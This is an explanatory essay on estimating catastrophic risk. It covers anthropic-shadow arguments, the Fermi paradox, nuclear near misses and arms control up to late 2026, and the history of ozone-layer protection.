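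This factor depends heavily on how deadly the catastrophe is. With *P* still at 0.5, the factor is 1.06 for a disaster that humanity survives nine times in ten, and about 500 for one that it survives once in a thousand. If nobody can survive the disaster, anyone alive to look will find none in their past, however common such disasters are. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should place no confidence in estimates of such events based on history. Ćirković (2007) made an earlier version of the argument in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, explaining that people can expect a huge catastrophe tomorrow but cannot expect to find traces of one from yesterday.

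The effect could not explain the absence of nuclear war since 1945, because most nuclear wars would leave a great many survivors who remembered what had happened. To leave no observers, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment where humans live, as *Extinction of the human species* points out, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. The effect therefore applies to extinction and has little bearing on disasters that kill even a large part of humanity.

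Survivorship bias also matters less where scientists have evidence from beyond the Earth. Geologists who count old craters might underestimate the danger from very large asteroids, because if one had hit recently, there would be no geologists to count its crater. Astronomers can count the asteroids themselves, and that number doesn't depend on whether one has hit the Earth.

Ćirković and colleagues apply their argument to particle accelerators. In 1983 Rees and another astrophysicist, Piet Hut, considered whether an accelerator might set off a collapse of the vacuum, a change in empty space that would destroy everything it reached. They concluded that the risk could be dismissed because cosmic rays cause far more energetic collisions than any accelerator, and the Earth and Moon have survived them for about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this survival proves nothing,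 since nobody would exist to observe the Earth's destruction.

### Does survival count as evidence?

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) argues that the frequency of disasters in a long record is a fair guide to the true rate. Thomas accepts that survivors tend to find fewer disasters in their past than the true rate would suggest. But their survival is also evidence that the true rate is low, and Thomas argues that these two effects cancel.

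An example with two kinds of planet shows the cancellation. On dangerous planets, the chance of an eruption in each period is one in two, and on calmer planets it is one in eleven. Each eruption has a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone. If a million planets of each kind go through eleven periods, the expected results are:

| | Dangerous planets | Calmer planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
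| With people still alive after eleven periods | 1,393 | 391,000 |
| With people still alive and exactly one eruption in the past | 537 | 38,554 |

Suppose you live on one of these planets, don't know which kind it is, and find one eruption in the last eleven periods. The chance of an eruption in any period is probably close to the one in eleven that you found, because calmer planets outnumber dangerous ones by 72 to 1 among all the planets with your history. They do so even though, among planets with survivors, 39 per cent of the dangerous ones have this history and only 10 per cent of the calmer ones do, because hardly any dangerous planets have survivors.

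The factor of 5.5 is correct for someone who already knows that the planet is dangerous and wants to predict what its survivors will find. That doesn't mean someone who finds one eruption in eleven periods should multiply the rate by 5.5. Thomas compares this mistake to ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a medical test.

Thomas also imagines a Martian, Jill, who studies the Earth's geological record alongside an Earthling, Jack. If an eruption had killed everyone on Earth, Jill would still exist to discover it, but Jack would not. Since both have read the same record, he sees no reason for their estimates to differ just because Jack could not have found evidence of such an eruption.

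Toby Crisford had made much the same argument in a forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, online by 2022. He imagines two guns, one that fires 999 times out of 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, point it at yourself, pull the trigger and survive. Someone who keeps the same gun for a second round has about a 50 per cent chance of living through both rounds, compared with about 1 in 1,000 for someone who switches. But if you could learn nothing from surviving the first round, because you could not have observed the alternative, you would have no reason to prefer either gun for the second.

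A commenter, Jonas Moss, had argued that survivors learn nothing about which gun they hold, because they should calculate probabilities using only the outcomes they could see. The example of switching guns persuaded him that this reasoning was incoherent, because survivors would be treating survival as certain when learning about the gun but not when deciding whether to fire it again. He was still uncomfortable with treating non-existence as something one could have observed.

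Crisford allows an exception. If there are a great many inhabited planets, observers will exist somewhere whatever the rate of catastrophe, so their existence is little evidence about that rate. The shadow then returns if people reason as though they were a random sample of the observers who live at the same stage of their planet's history. Crisford finds this choice arbitrary, since it is unclear what "the same stage" would mean for aliens, and the effect disappears if the sample includes observers from other times. Thomas's argument also depends on a disputed principle about when people who are unsure who or where they are should match their beliefs to known chances. He thinks people should be able to reason about coins in the ordinary way without first resolving that dispute.

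Thomas and Crisford have the better case, at least for practical decisions. A rule that leads a survivor to swap a probably safe gun for a probably deadly one is a bad way to manage risk. Their argument would also make Hut and Rees's reasoning about accelerators somewhat more convincing again. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark had tried to avoid the anthropic shadow by using the date of the Earth's formation. If cosmic disasters were frequent, observers would most likely live on planets that had formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. Thomas reports that this method put the average gap between such disasters at 2.5 billion years or more. When he also counted the Earth's survival as evidence, the figure rose to 4.5 billion.

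The natural-risk bound holds on either view. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that humans might have needed a long time to become able to study their own past, in which case every scientist would find a long record of survival. They modelled this as a step that happens by chance, and found that even if the step were extremely slow on average, their upper limits on the extinction rate would rise by less than a factor of two. If extinction were very likely each year, the few species to produce scientists would be those that did so quickly, and their records would be short. The record would lose its value as evidence only if the step took a nearly fixed time of about 200,000 years. They find that implausible, partly because people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe. Thomas thinks even a fixed delay would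 need no correction, since surviving it would be evidence of a low extinction rate.

In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) accepts the shadow and thinks that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of 10 to 100, which would still leave millions of years. But he argues that a natural catastrophe might be long overdue, so a surprisingly small human action, such as causing moderate warming, could set it off. If Thomas is right, survival gives no special reason to think anything is overdue. The climate could still be fragile, but the evidence for that would have to come from climate science.

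For new technologies, the dispute makes little practical difference. Even taken at face value, the record since 1945 is too short to rule out a yearly risk of 3 per cent. If the anthropic shadow is real, people can learn even less from that record about extinction.

### Has nature already tried everything?

The Earth's record is much longer, and some people infer from it that natural processes would already have produced any easy way to destroy the world. Nielsen replies that understanding lets people search among possibilities that chance has hardly tried. The strength of that reply depends on how many possibilities there are. A small protein, for example, might be a chain of 100 amino acids, each of which can be any of 20 kinds, so there are about 10^130 such chains. If 10^30 cells had each made a new one every second for four billion years, they would have made about 10^47, or one in 10^83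 of the total. A biochemist who understands how proteins work does not need to try chains at random, and could find one that would practically never arise by accident.

Natural events are a much better test of a technology's safety when the technology only repeats what nature already does. Cosmic rays have smashed particles together at higher energies and more often than any accelerator could, so Hut and Rees could compare accelerator collisions with natural ones. No such comparison is available for a nuclear bomb, because it needs purified material in a precise arrangement.

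Disease falls in between. Germs have been mutating and competing for billions of years, which is some evidence that a disease able to kill every human does not arise easily. But natural selection favours germs that spread, and one that killed all its hosts would die with them. Someone designing a weapon could select for other traits, or combine traits that rarely occur together.

People can also save each other much of the search, even by just hinting that a solution exists. Nielsen writes that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that there was a very simple way to make a crude bomb, but would not describe it in full. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and worked out a design, knowing from Taylor's hint that the problem was worth his time. Getting the plutonium was still the main obstacle.

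The number of years humanity has survived is a poor measure of its experience with dangers that people discover through research. Two hundred thousand years in which nobody could read or alter a gene provide less evidence about engineered diseases than one decade in which thousands of laboratories can do both.

### The silence of other civilisations

If human history is too short, other planets might supply a longer record. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues at Los Alamos, "Where are they?" The galaxy has over 100 billion stars, and *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) cites estimates that a civilisation able to travel between them could spread across it in 1 to 100 million years. The galaxy is about 10 billion years old, yet astronomers have found no sign of such a civilisation. Sagan called it premature to infer that civilisations destroy themselves,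 but the idea persists. *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* (2025) connects self-made threats with a "great filter", a barrier that stops nearly all life from becoming a lasting, visible civilisation.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, object that self-destruction would have to be almost universal to explain why we have detected no alien civilisations. If a million civilisations had arisen in the galaxy and 99 per cent had destroyed themselves, 10,000 would remain. A theory that predicts the same fate for every species, whatever its biology or politics, relies on strong assumptions about aliens.

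Their main argument is that the silence should not have been surprising in the first place. Astronomers usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations with the Drake equation:

*N* = *R*∗ × *f*p × *n*e × *f*l × *f*i × *f*c × *L*

*R*∗ is the number of stars that form each year, *f*p is the share of stars with planets, and *n*e is the number of habitable planets around each of those stars. The next three factors are the share of habitable planets where life begins, the share of those where it becomes intelligent, and the share of intelligent species that become detectable. *L* is how many years a civilisation stays detectable. Most people multiply one best guess for each factor, which treats very uncertain numbers as if they were known.

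Sandberg and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simplified example. In it, a star produces a civilisation only if nine conditions hold, and the probability of each could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, and multiplying the nine guesses gives one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 in 10^44. But if each probability is drawn at random from its range, the galaxy is empty about 21 per cent of the time, because a few low values are enough to make the product tiny. The average is still 100 civilisations per galaxy, but some galaxies have a great many and others have none.

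They then drew values at random from published estimates of the real factors. The average result was 53 million civilisations in the galaxy and the median was 100, but 30 per cent of the results were below one. Before considering the lack of any sign of other civilisations, an astronomer who trusted the literature as a whole should therefore have put the chance that humans are alone in the galaxy at about one in three.

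The silence is also stronger evidence about some factors than others. Sandberg and colleagues find that estimates of *L* range from about 50 years to 10 billion years, or roughly eight powers of ten. They think uncertainty about how often life begins spans at least 200 powers of ten, because nobody knows which chemical steps it took or how likely they were. The difficulty could therefore easily lie billions of years in humanity's past, in which case the silence is no warning about its future.

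"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" may go slightly too far in saying that the paradox gives no grounds for pessimism about human survival. Suppose you think there is a 30 per cent chance that no other civilisation ever arose in the galaxy, and separately a 5 per cent chance that civilisations almost always destroy themselves. If those are the only possible explanations for why we see no sign of other civilisations, seeing none should raise your estimate of near-universal self-destruction from 5 to about 15 per cent. Someone who had been certain that civilisations arise often would have to raise it to 100 per cent, so most of the pessimism comes from that certainty.

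Other explanations would lower the figure further. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* suggests that no civilisation can keep growing exponentially. Some might collapse, but others might live sustainably for millions of years without spreading across the galaxy, and astronomers could easily miss them.

Sandberg and colleagues' argument depends on how little anyone knows about the origin of life. If biologists discovered that life had begun independently on Mars, it would be much harder to believe that life is rare, and the silence would be a more serious warning.

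## Does the nuclear record show control or luck?

Eighty-one years without nuclear war is too short a period to determine the yearly risk, so it matters a good deal how people avoided one. Governments negotiated treaties, sent inspectors and built safeguards, which suggests that they had the danger under control. But warning systems and commanders also made serious errors several times, and some writers think only luck prevented a war. Governments can hope for similar results from keeping the same procedures only if those procedures, rather than luck, kept the weapons unused.

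### The Baruch Plan

The first plan for control was the most ambitious, and it failed. In March 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, written by American officials and advisers, proposed an international body that would control the world's uranium and run every dangerous nuclear plant. Any such plant in national hands would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to work out whether it was meant for bombs or electricity.

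Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose as negotiator, took a stricter version to the United Nations in June. No member of the Security Council could veto punishments for violators, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted governments to ban and destroy the bombs first. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to stop its own work and open its territory while the Americans were still armed, whereas the Soviet proposal would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could detect cheating.

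*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews how scholars explain the failure of the Baruch Plan. Some blame growing Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Others stress that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Stalin had ordered an urgent bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan, so a fairer offer might have failed too. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. The plan was physically possible, but neither government trusted the other enough to go first.

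### Who has the bomb, and who gave it up?

In March 1963 President Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. In 2026 nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Comparing the two numbers somewhat overstates what arms control treaties achieved, because Kennedy was describing what might happen if efforts at control failed, and he was arguing for a test ban at the time.

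The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed in August 1963, stopped the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from exploding bombs in the air, under water or in space. It clearly reduced radioactive fallout, although France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. It did much less to slow the arms race. Both superpowers moved their tests underground and carried out more after the treaty than before. Governments signed a complete ban in 1996, but it has never come into force because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Even so, North Korea is the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device since 1998. A test ban is also a weak barrier to a first bomb, since a country can use a design it has never tested, as the United States did with the uranium bomb it dropped on Hiroshima.

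Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, five nuclear-armed states promised to negotiate towards disarmament. In return, the other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. According to the analysis Hatz reviews, the treaty worked better than the Baruch Plan because by then the superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from preventing other countries from getting the weapons.

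Inspectors compare a country's accounts with what they can measure, which makes it hard to divert material from a declared plant. They are much less likely to find an undeclared plant. Iraq, a member of the treaty, ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War, and the agency then sought wider powers. In 1992, inspectors noticed that North Korea's plutonium figures were inconsistent, but this did not stop the country from leaving the treaty in 2003 and testing a bomb in 2006.

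It is hard to tell how much the treaty achieved, because countries that don't want the bomb are the most willing to sign. In a 2016 study, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by estimating how willing each country was to join such treaties in general. They still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Their method can't capture every private reason a government might have, but it provides better evidence than simply comparing members with non-members.

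Perhaps the best evidence for control is the number of countries that gave up nuclear weapons or stopped pursuing them. By common counts, about thirty governments at least explored nuclear weapons, and ten built them. One of the ten, South Africa, made six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Sweden, Switzerland, Brazil, Argentina, Taiwan, South Korea and Libya stopped before building any, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet warheads left on their soil. These were deliberate decisions by many governments over several decades, so chance is a poor explanation for the pattern. Treaties were only part of the cause. The United States pressed Taiwan and South Korea hard to stop, and South Africa's government disarmed as the wars on its borders ended and apartheid collapsed.

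Arsenals have also shrunk. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, estimate that the number of warheads worldwide fell by 83 per cent, from about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 at the beginning of 2026. Two agreements helped. The 1987 INF Treaty eliminated a category of American and Soviet missiles, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*, and START I of 1991 required large cuts in long-range weapons. But Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the reduction came in the 1990s. The Cold War had just ended and both sides had far more weapons than they had a use for, so it is difficult to say how much they would have cut without a treaty.

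Smaller arsenals are more certain to reduce the damage from a nuclear war than the chance of one. About 2,100 warheads are ready for use at short notice, and a mistaken launch would require only a few of them. Nielsen notes that there are still enough warheads to destroy every city of more than 100,000 people.

### A submarine near Cuba

None of these measures does much about an error by a country that already has nuclear weapons. Nielsen writes that at least twice a single person chose to stop a full-scale nuclear exchange, and he thanks Vasily Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, but the evidence about both men is more complicated than his account suggests.

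On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships and aircraft were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2012), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, reports that the captains of the four submarines sent to Cuba had oral instructions to use their nuclear torpedoes if an American attack holed the hull. The US Navy was dropping small explosive charges as a signal to surface. Washington had explained the signal to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the captains later said the message never reached them.

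Vadim Orlov, a radio intelligence officer on board, described the scene in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*. The temperature was 45 to 50°C, the air was so bad that officers fainted, and the charges sounded like a sledgehammer on a metal barrel. Captain Valentin Savitsky, who had lost contact with the General Staff, shouted that the war might already have started and ordered an officer to prepare the nuclear torpedo. He then consulted the boat's political officer and Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

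Other Soviet officers described a second, more dangerous moment on the surface that night, when an American plane flew low over the submarine with its searchlight on and fired its guns nearby. According to Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, Savitsky thought the plane was attacking (National Security Archive, 2022). He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, and tried to go below, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed Savitsky down.

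The accounts disagree about how far the order went. In Ketov's account, it never reached the torpedo officer. In the version that Peace News takes from the historian Serhii Plokhy, the crew had begun preparing to fire and afterwards had to close the torpedo tube doors. Ketov was not on board, and the two B-59 officers whose recollections support the story did not see what happened on the tower. Arkhipov saw it, but in his only known public account, from 1997, he confirmed the gunfire and the captain's shock without mentioning a nuclear order or his own part in stopping one. He described the danger only as a hypothetical, saying that a captain might have dived by instinct and concluded that he was at war.

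Popular retellings add that three officers had to agree before firing and that Arkhipov alone refused. Peace News repeats the claim that all three had to agree, but it appears in neither Orlov's recollections nor the oral instructions that the National Security Archive describes. It seems likely that a frightened captain called for a nuclear weapon and that Arkhipov helped dissuade him. Nobody knows whether the captain would otherwise have fired it, or whether Kennedy would have responded to the loss of a warship by attacking the Soviet Union.

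### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive. Test data had entered the live warning system and ran for three minutes. NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*.

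Accounts conflict on how the military responded. The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* assured NATO allies that every command had identified the data as false in under six minutes and that no strategic nuclear unit had moved towards a higher alert. A few fighters took off, none with nuclear weapons. But the Union of Concerned Scientists writes that missile crews went to their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The telegram is more credible for dating from the same month as the alarm, but the department also had a reason to play the incident down. NATO was about to decide on new American missiles in Europe, and the department feared that Moscow would exploit the story. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already sent President Carter a worried message about the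 alarm.

The best-known part of the story, a phone call in the middle of the night, is the least certain. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote in a memoir quoted by Unredacted (2012) that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, had told him about being woken at three in the morning with news of 250 Soviet missiles. In the version in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Brzezinski was about to ring the president when he learned that the alarm was false. Notes that his military assistant, William Odom, made at the time raise doubts about whether the call happened that night, and Brzezinski may have combined two different alarms. Another alarm certainly occurred at about the right hour, because the White House memorandum *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (6 June 1980) mentions one in the early morning of 3 June. It also reports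 almost identical false data on the afternoon of 6 June, when some Strategic Air Command crews started their engines.

The Soviet false alarm of 1983 came at a worse time. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, describe the tension that autumn, when the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was in command of an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the system reported missiles coming from the United States. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* gives two of his reasons for doubting the report: he expected a real attack to be massive, but his monitors showed only five missiles, and the ground radars, which look for missiles rising above the horizon, showed none. He reported a false alarm. Investigators eventually found that a satellite had registered sunlight reflected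 from cloud tops as launches, and programmers rewrote the software to filter out such reflections.

Petrov had no power to launch anything. According to Chatham House, a London research institute, a report of a real attack could have led to a preliminary command, which would have opened the chain of command for a launch order. The country's leaders would still have had to give that order. They too would have had evidence of only five missiles, with no confirmation from radar, and they might well have waited. But they would have had only minutes to decide, and they deeply distrusted the American government. Petrov spared them a dangerous decision, but we can't tell what they would have decided. Russia Matters itself notes that people still debate how close such incidents came to causing war.

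In the last of the four incidents, a president did consider whether to launch nuclear weapons. On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it looked like a missile from an American submarine, possibly one meant to blind Russia's defences before a larger attack. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crew. Officers activated the briefcase through which President Yeltsin could authorise a launch. Within minutes they could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it came down in the sea near Spitsbergen. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used the briefcase for the first time. Some analysts treat this as the closest call since the Cold War. Others doubt that Yeltsin came close to a decision, since relations with Washington were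 fairly good and nothing else suggested an attack.

### Can an organisation be reliable enough?

The State Department's telegram about the 1979 incident told diplomats to emphasise that the system had safeguards against hasty action and that human judgement could override a malfunction. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, gave such confidence a theoretical basis. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where a mistake can easily kill people but serious accidents are rare. They attributed the rarity of accidents to overlapping checks, constant training, leaders who put safety first, and a habit of learning from small errors.

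The sociologist Charles Perrow proposed the opposing theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that some systems are so complicated, and their parts so tightly linked, that serious accidents are inevitable. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He chose American nuclear forces because they should have been an easy case for the optimists. They had plenty of money, strict discipline, and an obvious reason to avoid mistakes.

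He found a long series of mistakes, many of which the organisations had hidden or misunderstood. On 25 October 1962, during the missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile launched from Cuba towards Florida. It was a false alarm, caused by somebody running a test tape just as a satellite came over the horizon.

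Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. He makes an especially strong case that extra safeguards can cause accidents as well as prevent them. For example, an alarm meant to protect a base from saboteurs nearly sent nuclear weapons into the air. He makes an equally strong case that organisations learn slowly when an honest report would embarrass them. Test data caused false warnings in 1962 and 1979. After the second, the Air Force moved its testing away from the live system, but seven months later a faulty computer chip produced the alarms of June 1980.

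The optimists can reply that none of these errors led to a nuclear explosion, let alone a war, and Sagan accepted this. A system of overlapping checks is supposed to survive the failure of one. Such a system is very reliable if the checks fail independently. If a false warning has to pass three checks, and each misses one in a hundred, only one in a million gets through. But a crisis can weaken all the checks at once by making everyone tired, frightened and ready to believe in an attack. If each check then misses one in five, one in 125 gets through. On B-59, the heat, the lack of contact with Moscow and the explosions all pushed the captain towards the same wrong conclusion.

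In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), the French political scientist Benoît Pelopidas argues that scholars and officials underrate luck and are overconfident about how far people can manage nuclear crises, partly because they know the crises ended well and assume that good management was the reason. They also work from incomplete records. Historians writing about the missile crisis in the 1980s did not know that B-59 was carrying a nuclear torpedo, and far less is public about incidents in China, India, Pakistan or Israel than in the United States. Some participants in the missile crisis shared Pelopidas's view, including Dean Acheson, who advised Kennedy during the crisis and later credited its peaceful end to "plain dumb luck".

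Luck is hard to use as an explanation, though, because almost everything involves some chance. Arkhipov sailed on B-59 rather than one of the other three submarines by chance, but his rank, his training and the navy's decision to put a senior officer on board were not chance. Petrov used his judgement, as a human operator is there to do. The term fits much better when nobody planned the thing that helped, such as an officer getting stuck on a stairway. Governments can't arrange for that kind of accident to happen again, whereas they can train more people like Petrov.

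### What near misses tell us about the risk

Each near miss is a warning, but surviving it is also evidence that such incidents are less dangerous than people feared. Suppose there have been ten serious incidents, each with a 5 per cent chance of causing nuclear war. The chance of avoiding war in all ten was then 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. If each had a 20 per cent chance, it was 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 85 per cent, because 60/(60 + 11) is roughly 0.85.

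This is still not much comfort. With those odds, the chance that the next incident causes a war is about 7 per cent, and the chance of getting through another ten is only about 52 per cent. But the result depends on having considered only two possibilities, both of them quite dangerous. A third possibility, that each incident had just a 0.1 per cent chance of causing war, changes the picture:

| Chance that each incident causes war | Chance of coming through ten | Probability before | Probability after |
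|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 33% | 58% |
| 5% | 60% | 33% | 35% |
| 20% | 11% | 33% | 6% |

Survival alone will always favour the view that the incidents were nearly harmless. Counting the incidents does not help much either. Laplace's rule, applied to ten incidents that all ended safely, gives the next one a 1 in 12 chance of causing war. With ten incidents in 81 years, that is about 1 per cent a year, close to the figure the rule gives when applied to the years instead of the incidents. If historians found thirty more incidents in the archives, each would look much less dangerous, but incidents would be four times as frequent, and the yearly figure would be about 1.2 per cent.

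What had already failed in each incident, and how much more had to go wrong before somebody fired, therefore matter more than the number of incidents. In 1979 the alarm still had to hold up against other sensors, and a president then had to believe it. In 1983 the satellites had failed, but the radars had not, and the Soviet leaders had not yet heard of an attack. B-59 looks considerably worse, because the weapon was on board and, as far as the documents show, one angry man could have ordered its use. If that incident had a 20 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war and nine others had half a per cent each, the chance of surviving all ten was about 76 per cent, and nearly all the danger came from the submarine. These percentages are only illustrative, and reasonable estimates could differ by a factor of ten.

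Even so, the risk was not always negligible. A safe system would not have left a captain who thought he was at war in charge of a nuclear torpedo, out of contact with his superiors. But luck was probably not the only thing that prevented a war. In calm periods, officers on both sides repeatedly checked false warnings against other evidence and rejected them. Control seems to have worked fairly well against faulty machines in peacetime and much less well in a crisis, when people had reasons to believe the worst.

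### Arms control at the end of 2026

Treaties can make crises rarer and give each side some knowledge of the other's arsenal, though they cannot prevent every false alarm. Most of the treaties that limited the American and Russian arsenals have ended. New START, the last of them, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, and the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reported that this left the two largest arsenals without a cap for the first time in more than half a century.

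The treaty had been losing its force for years. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that Russia also stopped the required data exchanges in 2023, although both sides said they were keeping to the limits. President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same, but President Trump did not take up the offer. His administration argued that a treaty with Russia alone no longer made sense because it left out China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons. China refuses to join, arguing that it has far fewer warheads than the other two. Kristensen and colleagues put its total at 620, compared with 5,420 for Russia and 5,042 for the United States.

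Russian and American officials agreed in February that talks should start soon, and their armed forces restored a channel for high-level contact that had been closed since 2021. By late September, negotiations had still not begun. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes the Kremlin's spokesman as saying that the negotiations would take a long time in any case.

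The Non-Proliferation Treaty still binds its members, but in May 2026 their review conference ended without a final document for the third time in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the main obstacle was a dispute over Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear sites that were under international safeguards. Many other countries wanted the conference to express concern that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that negotiators had also dropped a direct call for a successor to New START. The attacks may do more harm than the failed conference if other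 governments conclude that accepting inspectors protects them less than a bomb would.

The long fall in warhead numbers is probably ending too. The total has kept falling only because Russia and the United States are still dismantling retired weapons, while the stockpiles available for use are growing again. SIPRI, the Stockholm research institute, expects the world total to start rising in the coming years as countries dismantle fewer old warheads and deploy more new ones (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

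On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen, the first meeting of the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. They repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". That statement came two years before the INF Treaty and six before START I, so such a declaration can be a first step. The 2026 declaration promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* points out that it set no deadline or format and did not commit the three countries to a new treaty. According to *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with it.

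## Why was the ozone layer saved while lead, asbestos and carbon dioxide took far longer?

Governments keep nuclear weapons so they can threaten their rivals. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), leaded petrol, asbestos and carbon dioxide did their damage as a side effect of useful products, so no government had a military reason to want the damage. That should have made all four easier to deal with than nuclear weapons, but only the response to CFCs was quick. The dates below are approximate because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as the first credible warning and the decisive action.

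| | First credible warning | Decisive action | Years between | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 13 | Nearly all production for release has ended, and the ozone layer is recovering |
| Leaded petrol | 1922–25 | American limits, 1973–85 | About 50–60 | No country has sold it for road vehicles since 2021 |
| Asbestos | 1898 | British and EU bans, 1999–2005 | About 100 | Mines still produce over a million tonnes a year |
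| Carbon dioxide | 1979 | None sufficient yet | 47 so far | Total emissions are at a record high |

The American engineer Thomas Midgley helped create both the lead problem and the ozone problem. At General Motors he led the work that put lead into petrol in 1921, and in 1928 he and his colleagues developed CFCs to replace the poisonous or flammable gases then used in refrigerators. Nielsen counts such inventors among those who meant to help humanity, and observes that critics made little progress because the benefits looked so large and the harms were easy to dispute.

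### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. A thin layer of it in the stratosphere, mostly 15 to 35 kilometres up, absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that would otherwise burn skin and damage crops. CFCs do not burn, poison people or react with much else, which made them excellent refrigerants. The same stability lets them survive for decades and drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light finally breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine then takes part in two reactions:

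Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can react with ozone again. One atom can destroy around 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere, so a very small amount of CFC can do a lot of damage.

Over most of the world, nearly all the chlorine in the stratosphere is bound in two compounds that don't destroy ozone. But over Antarctica each winter, a ring of winds called the polar vortex encloses air cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere (NOAA, 2026). The two compounds react on the surface of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, it splits the gas into atoms that destroy much of the ozone overhead within weeks, which nobody had predicted.

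### From a theory to a treaty

The British scientist James Lovelock had measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic and found that almost all the CFC-11 ever made was still in the atmosphere. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out that CFCs could eventually destroy ozone and published their warning in *Nature* in June 1974. They had no measurements of lost ozone and relied on laboratory chemistry and a calculation.

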